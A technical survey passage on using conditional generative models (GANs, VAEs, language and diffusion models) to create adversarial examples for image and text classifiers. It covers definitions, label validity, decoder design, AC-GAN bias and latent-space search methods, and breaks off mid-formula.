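# Conditional generative models for producing adversarial examples in text and images

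## What an adversarial example is and where its true label comes from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Most research deals with classifiers, which sort images or texts into a fixed list of classes, and most attacks on them slightly alter an existing input. A conditional generative model instead produces new inputs of a class that the user names, so an attacker can keep requesting stop signs or favourable film reviews until the classifier gets one wrong. An altered photograph of a stop sign keeps the original's label, but a newly generated image has no label until someone establishes that it shows a stop sign.

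### One photograph, slightly changed

The best-known adversarial example starts from a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out for every pixel value whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. They then moved each value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

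x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y its label, J the loss that GoogLeNet was trained to minimise, and ε the size of the step. They set ε to .007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees the same panda before and after, but GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda and the altered copy, with high confidence, as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the pair. Such a small step can change the classification because it alters so many pixels at once. If a classifier multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and adds up the results, changing each value by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. For a photograph at the size that classifiers like GoogLeNet typically take, n is about 150,000.

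Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found and named the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier return a wrong label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, another early image classifier, to label a column of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Later work settled on the rule that the changed image x′ must lie within a distance ε of the original, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and the classifier must get it wrong. The distance is usually measured with a norm such as L∞ (the largest change to any pixel value), L2 (the straight-line distance) or L0 (the number of pixels changed). *SDM* (2026), a paper on testing the robustness of classifiers, still uses this rule. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after a decade of work, neural networks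 are still far less robust than human vision.

The bound on distance hides the attack, since nobody notices a change of .007, and it also determines the label of x′. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter what an image shows, so x′ gets the label of x without anyone having to look at it. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained classifiers on such images, described a labeler that "copies labels from nearby points".

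The bound is an imperfect test of both whether a change is subtle and whether it preserves the true label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any of these norms, so the bound excludes many well-hidden changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to turn handwritten MNIST digits into other digits while staying within the bound. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an L∞ bound of 0.3, people gave a new label to 21% of the images altered by an automated search. At a bound of 0.4, they relabeled 37% of the images altered by the search and 88% of those altered by hand. One classifier had a mathematical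 proof that it would give the original label for 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on 12% of the hand-altered images.

Those bounds are large. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images, the usual limit is 8/255 per pixel value. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that roughly 10% of images attacked within this limit no longer fit their label. Their human study was small, and its images came from attacks on an unusually robust classifier, which mislead people more than attacks on ordinary classifiers. Copying the original image's label looks safe for a step of .007 and gets less safe as the bound grows.

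A better distance measure would not solve the problem, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always separates the classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, anyone who could compute the distance could label a new image without error by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

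### Removing the bound

Attackers have little reason to keep their changes within the bound. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could detect next to the original, and found no compelling example. A spammer, for instance, writes the message from scratch and cares only that the advertisement gets through. Two looser requirements in their taxonomy fit the generative case. A content-constrained input must show a certain kind of thing, such as a cat, but it can be any cat. A non-suspicious input must look real to a person. Without the bound, a generative method needs other ways to keep the input in its class and make it look ordinary, and these may be separate mechanisms.

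Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down what is left of the definition. Let f be the attacked classifier. Let o be an oracle, a function that returns the label people would give, and let O be the set of images for which it returns one; they take O to hold all images that look realistic to humans. With T a set of labelled test images, the perturbation-based adversarial examples are

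Aₚ = { x′ ∈ O : some x ∈ T has ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′) }

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

An image belongs to Aᵤ if people can label it and the classifier disagrees with them. To belong to Aₚ, it must also be close to an original image that the classifier labels correctly and that people give the same label. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition only for altered images, which also limits how modified the result may look to people.

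An image in Aᵤ may have no original to take its label from, so Song and colleagues use the class they asked the generator for. Their conditional generative model g turns a latent vector z (a short list of random numbers) and a class y into an image g(z, y). If g were perfect, o(g(z, y)) would equal y for every z, and the attacker would only have to find a z with f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Real generators sometimes produce images that don't match the requested class, so people had to check them. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image, and Song and colleagues used the majority vote in place of o. The workers could also choose "N/A" for images that looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels, so the procedure works, at least for clear digits. Brown, Carlini and colleagues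 (2018), who proposed a contest for attacks of this kind in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, also concluded that human judges have to look at every submission when there is no labelled image close by.

The set O matters because it excludes fooling images, which mean nothing to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of pictures and keeps whichever raise the classifier's score for some class. The results were static and abstract patterns that AlexNet placed in familiar classes with over 99% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues found the same weakness in a more modern network by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was over 90% confident of a given class. Their images for a single CIFAR-10 class varied along about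 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary along ten or twenty. They found the same with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and gibberish captions did no worse than meaningful ones. An attacker who searches pixel space freely will therefore mostly find meaningless images, which is a good practical reason to search a generator's outputs instead.

Researchers disagree on how the oracle should treat inputs that nobody can label. Tramèr and colleagues assign them to a "garbage class", which serves the same purpose as an N/A button in a labeling task. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, define the oracle on every allowable image, which, taken literally, means that even an image of static must have a class.

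Natural errors are real photographs that a classifier gets wrong even though no attacker has altered them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. For dragonflies alone, they downloaded 81,413 pictures. They removed those that ResNet-50 classifiers got right or nearly right, which left 8,925, then filtered for variety, which left 1,452, and picked 80 by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored around 2% on the finished set, compared with an estimated 90% for graduate students. The human estimate means that a careful person disagreed with the official label on about one photograph in ten. Larger models trained on web-scale image collections have since done far better, though *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that handle images and text together, still uses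 the set.

Natural errors belong to Aᵤ if people can label them, but most fall outside Aₚ, which requires a correctly classified original nearby. Collins and colleagues drop that requirement and allow a change of size zero, so in their scheme every natural error also counts as a constrained example. None of these formulas depends on where an input came from, so they apply equally to photographs and generated pictures.

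### Three awkward cases

Song and colleagues imagine an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign, with a different font and a smaller size, instead of putting stickers on an existing one. A photograph of the new sign would have no close neighbour in T, so it is not in Aₚ. Drivers still read it as a stop sign, so if f classifies it as a speed limit sign, the wider definition correctly includes it in Aᵤ. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an attacker would alter signs subtly when it is much easier to put a bag over one. They are probably right about which an attacker would choose. But a person looking at the bag would not see a stop sign either, so o and f would not disagree, and the bag is more a problem for road safety than for classifiers.

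A digit halfway between 4 and 9 is harder to label. Suppose three people out of five call it a 4, two call it a 9, and f classifies it as a 9. Song and colleagues used a majority vote, under which o(x) is 4 and the image is an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues required more than 70% of labellers to agree, so they would not count it. Brown and colleagues required unanimity, and based their contest on telling birds from bicycles so that such cases would be rare. The single label o(x) therefore depends on both people's opinions and the rule for combining them. This matters for generated digits because a classifier is least certain between two classes, where people tend to be uncertain too, so an attack that searches for mistakes near f's boundary is likely to produce such ambiguous images.

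The definitions apply to text if one reads "sentence" for "image", but the bound does not carry over well. For example, the review "The plot is gripping from start to finish" remains favourable if "absorbing" replaces "gripping", but becomes unfavourable if "tedious" does. With "grasping", a puzzled reader will probably still take it as praise, though no reviewer would write it. Each version differs from the original by one word. If f switches to "unfavourable" for the "tedious" version, it is right, yet a count of changed answers would record a successful attack. The count would miss the error if f kept its original answer. Tramèr and colleagues call the corresponding failure on images an invariance adversarial example, and show a 3 that becomes a 5 after a change to only 20 pixels.

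### Four kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator, also called a decoder, turns a random latent vector z into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. A conditional GAN also gives the generator the requested class. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples. A plain GAN only maps z to an image, so it offers no direct way to find the z that would reproduce a given photograph.

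A variational autoencoder (VAE) does have a way back. It pairs the decoder with an encoder, which maps each training input to a small cloud of latent vectors, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from a random point in that cloud. Training minimises

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the left-hand term is large when the decoder rebuilds x badly, and the right-hand term is large when the cloud q(z | x) strays from a standard normal distribution p(z). Without the pull towards p(z), a fresh random z might land in a region for which the decoder never had any training. VAE images tend to be blurrier than those of a GAN, which is a handicap for anyone who wants them to pass as photographs.

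A word-level language model writes text by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary given the words so far, picking one, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore the product p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on. A class label at the start of the text, or a prompt that asks for a favourable review, makes the model conditional. In its plain form the model has no latent vector, and the variety comes from the random choice of words. Because words are discrete, no word lies .007 away from "gripping", and methods that nudge an image along a gradient need reworking before they apply to sentences.

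A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise to an image until only static remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. Up to sign and scale, the network's estimate is the gradient of log p(xₜ), the direction in which the noisy image xₜ would become more probable. Because the image takes shape gradually, a method called guidance can add a term at each step that pushes it towards a class.

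### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, f(x) ≠ y, where y is the true label. In a targeted attack, the classifier must give one particular wrong answer t, as in the ostrich example. Untargeted attacks can succeed easily, through errors less serious than mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. Wiyatno and colleagues mention the ImageNet classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolflike dogs that a classifier may confuse without much harm.

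Attackers also differ in their access to f. An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier's inner workings, including its weights, and can compute gradients as in the panda formula. An attacker with score-based access submits inputs and gets back a probability for each class. They can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input, but this takes many queries. Label-only access returns just the most probable class, so a query is informative mainly when that class changes. Wiyatno and colleagues use "black-box" for any attacker who sees outputs but no internals, which covers both score-based and label-only access. An attacker with no access to f can still attack their own classifier and hope that the example transfers, meaning that it also fools f. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks with different layers and different training data.

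Whatever the model, goal and access, we still need to know whether each method's finished inputs carry their intended labels and look real. Attack success rate, the share of outputs that f gets wrong, measures neither. Unless people have checked the labels, a program computes this rate by comparing f(g(z, y)) with the requested class y. If the generator draws a realistic 9 when asked for a 4, and f classifies it as a 9, the program counts a successful attack even though f is right. The "grasping" review keeps its label but reads unnaturally. The static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved neither carries the intended label nor looks real, yet it fools the classifier almost every time. The validity rate counts only outputs that fool f and carry the intended label according to people, but it doesn't measure realism. That needs a separate test, in which people try to tell the generated inputs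 from ordinary ones.

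## How an image decoder is told which class to draw

A decoder for handwritten digits turns a few dozen random numbers and a label into 784 pixel values. The layers that enlarge the image strongly affect whether the digit looks real. Whether the decoder draws the requested digit depends on how the label enters the network and whether training penalises the decoder for not using the label.

### From a latent vector to 28 by 28 pixels

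A decoder that draws digits can take as input a latent vector z of 64 numbers joined to the label, which is written as a one-hot vector of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place of the requested digit and 0 everywhere else. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns these 74 numbers into 6,272, which the decoder treats as a 7-by-7 grid with 128 values (channels) at each position. A transposed convolution enlarges the grid to 14 by 14 with 64 channels, and a second enlarges it to 28 by 28 with a single channel, the brightness of each pixel. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a similar decoder to look for digits that a classifier gets wrong, but theirs had three transposed convolutions and no label input.

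An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and adds up the products at each position. A transposed convolution, as described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), multiplies the whole kernel by each input value, places the resulting copies on a larger grid and adds them where they overlap. For example, if the input is (3, 5), the kernel is (1, 2, 1) and the stride is 2, the copies are (3, 6, 3) and (5, 10, 5), and the second starts two places after the first. They overlap in the middle place, so the output is (3, 6, 8, 10, 5). Images are handled the same way along both axes, and training sets the kernel's weights.

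Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain the name "transposed convolution" in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. Sliding a 3-by-3 kernel over a 4-by-4 image gives a 2-by-2 result, so one can write the convolution as a matrix that turns 16 numbers into 4. The transpose of that matrix turns 4 numbers into 16. They advise against the older name "deconvolution" because this restores the shape of the original image but not its contents.

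The output size follows from where the copies land. With i input values, stride s and a kernel of length k, the last copy starts s(i − 1) places after the first, so together they cover s(i − 1) + k places. Padding p then cuts p places off each end, which leaves

o = s(i − 1) + k − 2p.

A kernel of 4, a stride of 2 and a padding of 1 are convenient because they double the side of any input. A side of 7 becomes 2 · 6 + 4 − 2 = 14, and a side of 14 becomes 2 · 13 + 4 − 2 = 28.

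### Checkerboards and how to avoid them

A kernel of size 3 with stride 2 also nearly doubles the side length (7 becomes 13 with padding 1, and an extra row and column bring it to 14), but the copies of the kernel overlap unevenly. Along a row, two copies cover every second output position, and one copy covers each position in between. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so a pixel receives one, two or four contributions. If every input value and weight were 1, rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 would alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the fine grid in many generated images to this uneven overlap.

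Training could find weights that cancel the grid, but networks reportedly struggle to do so completely. The grid also appeared in images from untrained decoders with random weights, so the competition between generator and discriminator can't be the main cause. A kernel size of 4 with a stride of 2 gives every pixel away from the edges four contributions. This makes the artefacts milder but doesn't remove them, because the contributions pass through different weights, which need not balance.

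Odena, Dumoulin and Olah avoid the artefacts of transposed convolution by enlarging first and convolving afterwards. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each value into a 2-by-2 block, so the row (3, 5) becomes two rows of (3, 3, 5, 5). An ordinary convolution with stride 1 then computes every output pixel from the same number of neighbours. In one GAN with transposed convolutions in the last two layers, they found artefacts at two scales. Using a transposed convolution only in the last layer removed the coarser pattern, and using none removed both.

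The grid matters to an attacker because people may recognise a generated image by it. Also, if the attacked classifier reacts to the grid, its mistake reveals little about how it handles the digit's shape, which the new digit was drawn to test.

Larger decoders usually place these steps inside residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction F(h) to its input h and outputs h + F(h), which makes deep networks easier to train because the gradient can pass through the addition unchanged. Zhao and colleagues switched to residual blocks for 64-by-64 photographs of churches and towers, with nearest-neighbour enlargement inside each block, and Song and colleagues used them even for digits. Using residual blocks does not in itself prevent checkerboard patterns, which depend on how the blocks enlarge their input.

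### Feeding in the label

Joining a one-hot label vector to z adds a fixed pattern for that class to the 7-by-7 grid. The 1 selects a single column of the first layer's weights, w_y, so the layer computes Wz + w_y for class y. Later layers do not receive the label as an input.

A learned embedding replaces the one-hot vector of 0s and 1s with a short vector for each class, which the network looks up in a table and adjusts during training. This changes little for ten digits, but for the thousand classes of ImageNet it keeps the input short and lets similar classes have similar vectors.

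Class-specific normalisation brings the label back at every layer. The layer first shifts and scales each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a scale and an offset that belong to the class:

h′ = γ_y · (h − μ)/σ + β_y.

A channel that helps draw closed loops might have a large γ for the digit 8 and a γ near zero for the digit 1.

None of this guarantees that the decoder uses the label. If the discriminator receives only the image, a perfect 7 in response to a request for a 4 costs the decoder nothing, and w_y may come to control the thickness of the stroke, or nothing at all. One answer is to give the discriminator the label too. It then compares real images and their labels with generated images and the labels requested for them, and a 7 that comes with the label 4 is easy to reject however well drawn it is. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers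 GAN*, note that most such networks simply join the label or its embedding to the input or to a later layer. The projection discriminator, which produced better images, takes an inner product instead. Its score has the form

ψ(φ(x)) + v_y · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a vector of image features and v_y a learned vector for the class. The term on the left measures whether the image looks real, and the one on the right whether its features fit the label.

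### The auxiliary-classifier GAN

In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) train the discriminator to predict an image's class label instead of receiving it as input. The discriminator also predicts, as usual, whether the image is real or generated. Training improves both predictions and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator assigns to the intended class and classifies as real.

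Song and colleagues chose this design, known as AC-GAN, for their attack. They used the Wasserstein form, in which a critic d gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability. With c for the auxiliary classifier, which is separate from the attacked classifier f, the critic and c together minimise

E[d(g(z, y))] − E[d(x)] − E[log c(y | x)] + λ E[(‖∇d(x̃)‖₂ − 1)²],

and the generator minimises

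−E[d(g(z, y))] − E[log c(y | g(z, y))].

In the critic's loss, the first two terms lower the scores of generated images and raise those of real ones. The third trains c to label real images correctly. The last is a gradient penalty that keeps the slope of d close to 1 at x̃, a random point on the line between a real and a generated image. Without it, the critic could widen the gap in scores just by making d steeper, and the generator would get poor gradients.

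The generator's loss has one term for realism and one for the label. If c gives the requested class a probability of 0.9, the label term adds about 0.1 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of log c, which would reward digits that c can't recognise. It is evidently a slip.)

Odena and colleagues measured how well the label term worked on ImageNet. Adding classes had lowered image quality, so they trained 100 separate AC-GANs on ten classes each. Inception, an existing classifier, assigned the requested label to 10.1% of the 128-by-128 outputs and the correct label to 81% of real photographs at that resolution. People might have labeled the images differently, but a gap that wide leaves little doubt that most of the generated images did not clearly show their class. Image generators have improved greatly since then.

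### Collapsed variety and blur

Label accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a decoder that had memorised one good picture per class would score well. Odena and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the images within each class were to each other. In 84.7% of classes, the generated images varied more than the photographs in the least varied real class, which is an easy standard to meet. Classes that lacked variety also tended to lack realism, and 74% of them had a label accuracy of 1% or less.

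The GAN loss is partly responsible for such collapse. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain that the usual discriminator needs only one boundary between real and generated images, so the generator can push all its images just across that boundary without covering the real ones. They tested this on StackedMNIST, which combines three digits in each image, giving 1,000 possible combinations. DCGAN, an early network built from transposed convolutions, produced 99 of them. Their R3GAN, whose loss compares each generated image with a real one, produced all 1,000. These models had no labels. A working label would make a decoder cover all ten digits, but the decoder could still draw the same 4 every time the label is 4, leaving an attacker who varies z almost nothing to search.

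The auxiliary classifier can make collapse more likely. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) reports that AC-GANs collapse easily and that a smaller weight on the classifier term helps. *Rebooting ACGAN* (2021) links collapse early in training to overly large features and gradients, and finds that training tends to prioritise classifying images over distinguishing real ones from generated ones.

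Autoencoder images are blurry because the decoder averages. Suppose a pixel is black in half of the training images that share a region of latent space and white in the other half. With black as 0 and white as 1, a decoder that outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that outputs either black or white has an average squared error of 0.5. Mid-grey therefore gives the lowest error, and many such pixels make a blurred digit. Blur also removes class information. When Odena and colleagues shrank real photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, Inception's accuracy fell to 24%.

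A conditional autoencoder can also leave its label unused, because the encoder receives the finished image and can store the class in z. The KL term of the loss discourages this by penalising information in z but not in the label.

### Why an auxiliary classifier favours easy images

The label term has a side effect that matters for attacks. Shu, Bui and Ermon (2017), in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, split it into two parts:

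−E[log c(y | x)] = H(Y | X) + E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ c(y | x))],

where x is a generated image and p(y | x) the probability that the generator drew it in response to label y. The KL part shrinks as c gets better at guessing the requested label. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about that label which remains once one has the image. A shape that the decoder draws equally often for 4 and for 9 contributes log 2, or about 0.69, and a clear 4 contributes nothing. Real handwriting includes some doubtful digits, so a decoder that copied it faithfully would have a higher loss than one that left them out.

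To show the effect, they built a contrived dataset in which class A held 0s and 1s and class B held 0s and 2s. Half of the images were 0s, which gave no clue to their class. As the weight of the label term grew, the AC-GAN drew fewer 0s, and above a weight of 2 it drew almost none. The effect was milder on ordinary MNIST, where the AC-GAN favoured plain strokes for the digit 1 and dropped 1s with serifs, which look a little like 2s. Its digits even got a higher Inception Score than the real ones (9.94 against 9.80), because the score rewards clearly recognisable and varied classes.

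Gong and colleagues agree with Shu and colleagues that there is a bias but disagree about its cause. Shu and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between the label term and the realism term, so it should be slight when the label term has a small weight. Gong and colleagues saw low variety at small weights too. They prove that even if the generated images as a whole match the real ones perfectly, the label term is lowest when each image belongs to only one class, the one to which c assigns the highest probability. Ambiguous digits could then still be generated, but a shape between 4 and 9 would appear under only one of the two labels. In a test with three overlapping bell curves, the AC-GAN separated them at the classifier's boundaries.

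The proposed fix is a second classifier, trained only on generated images, which the generator learns to fool. This offsets the missing H(Y | X). On the overlapping digits, it kept the share of 0s close to one half at every weight. The projection discriminator also recovered the bell curves under the standard loss, but not under the hinge loss that people often prefer in practice.

Song and colleagues trained c only on real images, whereas the original AC-GAN also used generated ones. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) shows that the problem remains either way, because even when the generator matches the data perfectly, the label term still pushes it away. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) gives two examples in which the Wasserstein form provably learns a biased distribution.

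The bias is real, but how much it hinders an attacker is less clear. It makes the decoder draw fewer images near the border between the true classes, as c has learned them, which is not the border of the attacked classifier f. Many images near the true border would be too ambiguous to make good adversarial examples anyway. Losing the 1s with serifs does matter, because people read them easily and a classifier may not. The bias did not stop Song and colleagues from searching an AC-GAN's latent space and finding images that f got wrong. People gave the intended label to between 84% and 91% of the results against three adversarially trained classifiers. But Song and colleagues chose digits and faces sorted by gender because the labels were fairly clear, and they ran no search on an unbiased decoder, so their success rate doesn't measure how many of f's mistakes their decoder was unable to draw.

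### What survives in the generators of 2025 and 2026

Transposed convolution has become less common. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues designed as a minimal modern GAN, enlarges images by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels instead of copying them. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah had trouble getting bilinear enlargement to work and preferred nearest-neighbour, so the best method probably depends on the rest of the network. Many other recent generators are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and need no chain of enlarging layers.

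*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-pass decoder g(z, y) that turns noise z and an ImageNet label y into a 256-by-256 image. It reached an FID of 1.54, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN and 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL, two older GANs. FID is a distance between the features of generated and real images, so lower is better. It describes whole sets of images and does not measure whether people would give any one image its intended label. The decoder's input is a 32-by-32 grid of noise with four channels, or 4,096 numbers, rather than the short latent vector of earlier decoders. Its output is a grid of the same size, which the decoder of a variational autoencoder then turns into pixels. Autoencoders are now used mainly in this way, to compress images for another model.

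Learned embeddings and class-specific normalisation are both still in use. Deng and colleagues feed in the label through adaptive layer normalisation, which computes the scales and offsets from the label's embedding. The model in *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) draws an image patch by patch, and it looks up 16 vectors for the class and places them in front of the patches. Diffusion transformers normally embed the label once and reuse that embedding at every step. *Embedding Prediction Helps Image Generation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds embeddings that a second network predicts at each step from the half-finished image. R3GAN leaves out normalisation altogether because Huang and colleagues consider it harmful to GAN training.

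Direct comparison with real images of the class has replaced the auxiliary classifier, which rewarded images that were easy to classify. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) trains a one-pass generator by matching its outputs to real images class by class. Deng and colleagues pull each generated image towards real images of its class and push it away from other generated ones to keep the outputs varied. Classification still helps indirectly, since they compare images using another network's features, and fine-tuning that network to classify lowered the FID from 4.28 to 3.36.

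The pressure away from class borders has not gone, though. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that guidance pushes a diffusion model's samples away from the borders between classes. Deng and colleagues built a similar control into training. With strength α, their generator aims for

α · p(x | y) − (α − 1) · p(x),

where p(x | y) is the distribution of real images of class y and p(x) that of all real images. Any α above 1 makes images rarer if they are also common in other classes. Their best FID came at α = 1, where the second term vanishes and the target is simply the real images of the class, doubtful ones included.

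## Searching a decoder's latent space for misclassified images

An attacker with a trained decoder can keep its weights fixed, vary only the latent vector z, and run the target classifier f on each generated image until f gives the output they want. Searching the decoder's outputs instead of pixel space mostly avoids meaningless static, but the search can still end on an image of a class other than the intended one, particularly if the decoder has no label input to keep the class constant.

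### Starting from a real image

Zhao and colleagues used a decoder without a label input. For digits, it turned 64 random numbers into an image through transposed convolutions, and it had learned from unlabelled images. Each search started from a real image x, so they needed a latent vector that would reproduce x, which a GAN does not supply. They therefore trained a second network, the inverter I, to run the decoder G backwards. For images, its loss is

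E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + E‖z − I(G(z))‖.

The left-hand term compares a real image with its reconstruction, made by passing the image through the inverter and then the decoder. The right-hand term measures how well the inverter recovers a random z from its decoded image, which keeps the inverter's outputs in the region of latent space the decoder was trained on.

The attack then looks for the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

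z* = argmin ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

The finished image is G(z*). The search measures distance between latent vectors instead of between pixels, assuming that nearby vectors decode to similar images. A short move might thicken one stroke of a digit and thin another, which changes some pixels a lot but looks like ordinary handwriting.

The simpler of the two search methods works outwards from I(x) in thin rings. It draws 5,000 random vectors within 0.01 of I(x), decodes them and runs f on the images. If no prediction changes, it repeats this in the ring between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. In the first ring where any prediction changes, it returns the misclassified image whose vector is closest to I(x). The search needs only the predicted class, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. It is slow, however. Against LeNet, an early convolutional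 network, the adversarial examples were at an average distance of 1.61, which takes about 160 rings, or 800,000 queries, to reach for one image.

The faster method, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide region. If any sampled vector changes the prediction, the closest one sets the new outer limit. If none does, the search samples the outer half of the region more densely. Once the range is narrower than one ring, the search works inwards ring by ring until it fails a set number of times in a row. Zhao and colleagues found that it was about four times as fast as the other method and gave similar results. Neither method can rule out a closer example, because a few thousand random directions cover a 64-dimensional space very thinly.

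### When the changed answer is right

The constraint f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x) compares two of the classifier's predictions and does not involve the true label. The method can therefore run on unlabelled data, but it can also return images that are not adversarial examples. For example, a search that starts from a 4 may close the gap at the top and produce a 9. If f classifies the new image as a 9, it is correct, but the image still meets the constraint. And if f misclassified x, the new prediction may be correct.

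A perfect classifier changes its answer only where people do, so the search could only return images whose true label had changed. Better classifiers should therefore push the search further out, towards real changes of class. The distances fit this, averaging 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, with 98.71%. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 neural networks that differed in size and training. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available. This seems reasonable, and it does not require the altered images to keep their true labels.

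They also ran a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants judged that 88% of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet. They found the changes more natural than those of the gradient method behind the panda example 78% of the time. They were asked about naturalness and closeness to the original, but not which digit the new image showed.

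The missing label check is a clear problem for the church and tower pictures. Zhao and colleagues trained the decoder on 126,227 photographs of each kind and attacked a simple network that told the two apart with 71.3% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. To change the prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and, in one case, changed a tree into a tower. In the other direction, it narrowed the Eiffel Tower and changed a woman into a building. These changes moved the pictures towards the class that f then predicted. A person who sees a tower where a tree used to be might well answer "tower" too, and many churches have towers anyway. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of these pictures the classifier got wrong.

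Zhao and colleagues also applied the framework to sentences. They acknowledge that it assumes small latent moves preserve the class, and they saw some larger moves change it. They add, correctly, that ordinary perturbation attacks rest on the same assumption, but it is much better justified for a step of .007 per pixel value than for a latent move large enough to make a tower appear in the image.

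### Starting from a requested class

Song and colleagues did without the real image. Their decoder g(z, y), an auxiliary-classifier GAN, takes the class y as an input, so the search can change z while y stays fixed. It starts from a random vector z⁰ and needs no inverter. For a targeted attack, in which f should answer t, they minimise

−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/k) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)).

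Here f(t | x) is the probability that f gives to class t, k is the length of z, and c is the auxiliary classifier trained with the GAN. The first term falls as f gives the wrong class t a higher probability. The second keeps z near its random start, and the third is lower when c still assigns the image to the requested class. An untargeted attack replaces t with whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability under f.

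The distance term is a soft limit on how far z moves from z⁰. In the targeted attack on MNIST, ε was 0.1 and λ₁ was 50. Moving every number in z by less than 0.1 therefore adds nothing to the loss, while moving every number by 0.15 adds 2.5 and by 0.3 adds 10. Raising the probability of the wrong class from 1% to 90% lowers the loss by about 4.5, which is enough to offset a move of 0.15 but not one of 0.3. Song and colleagues included this term mainly for variety, because otherwise every search for a given class might end at the same image. It should also help preserve the label, provided that the decoder's image at z⁰ shows the right class.

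The algorithm draws z⁰ from a standard normal distribution, sets z to z⁰, and takes between 100 and 500 gradient steps on the loss. These steps require white-box access to f. If f then gives the desired wrong answer, the algorithm keeps the image. Otherwise it discards the image and starts again from a new z⁰.

An optional extension adds a little noise to the decoded image:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

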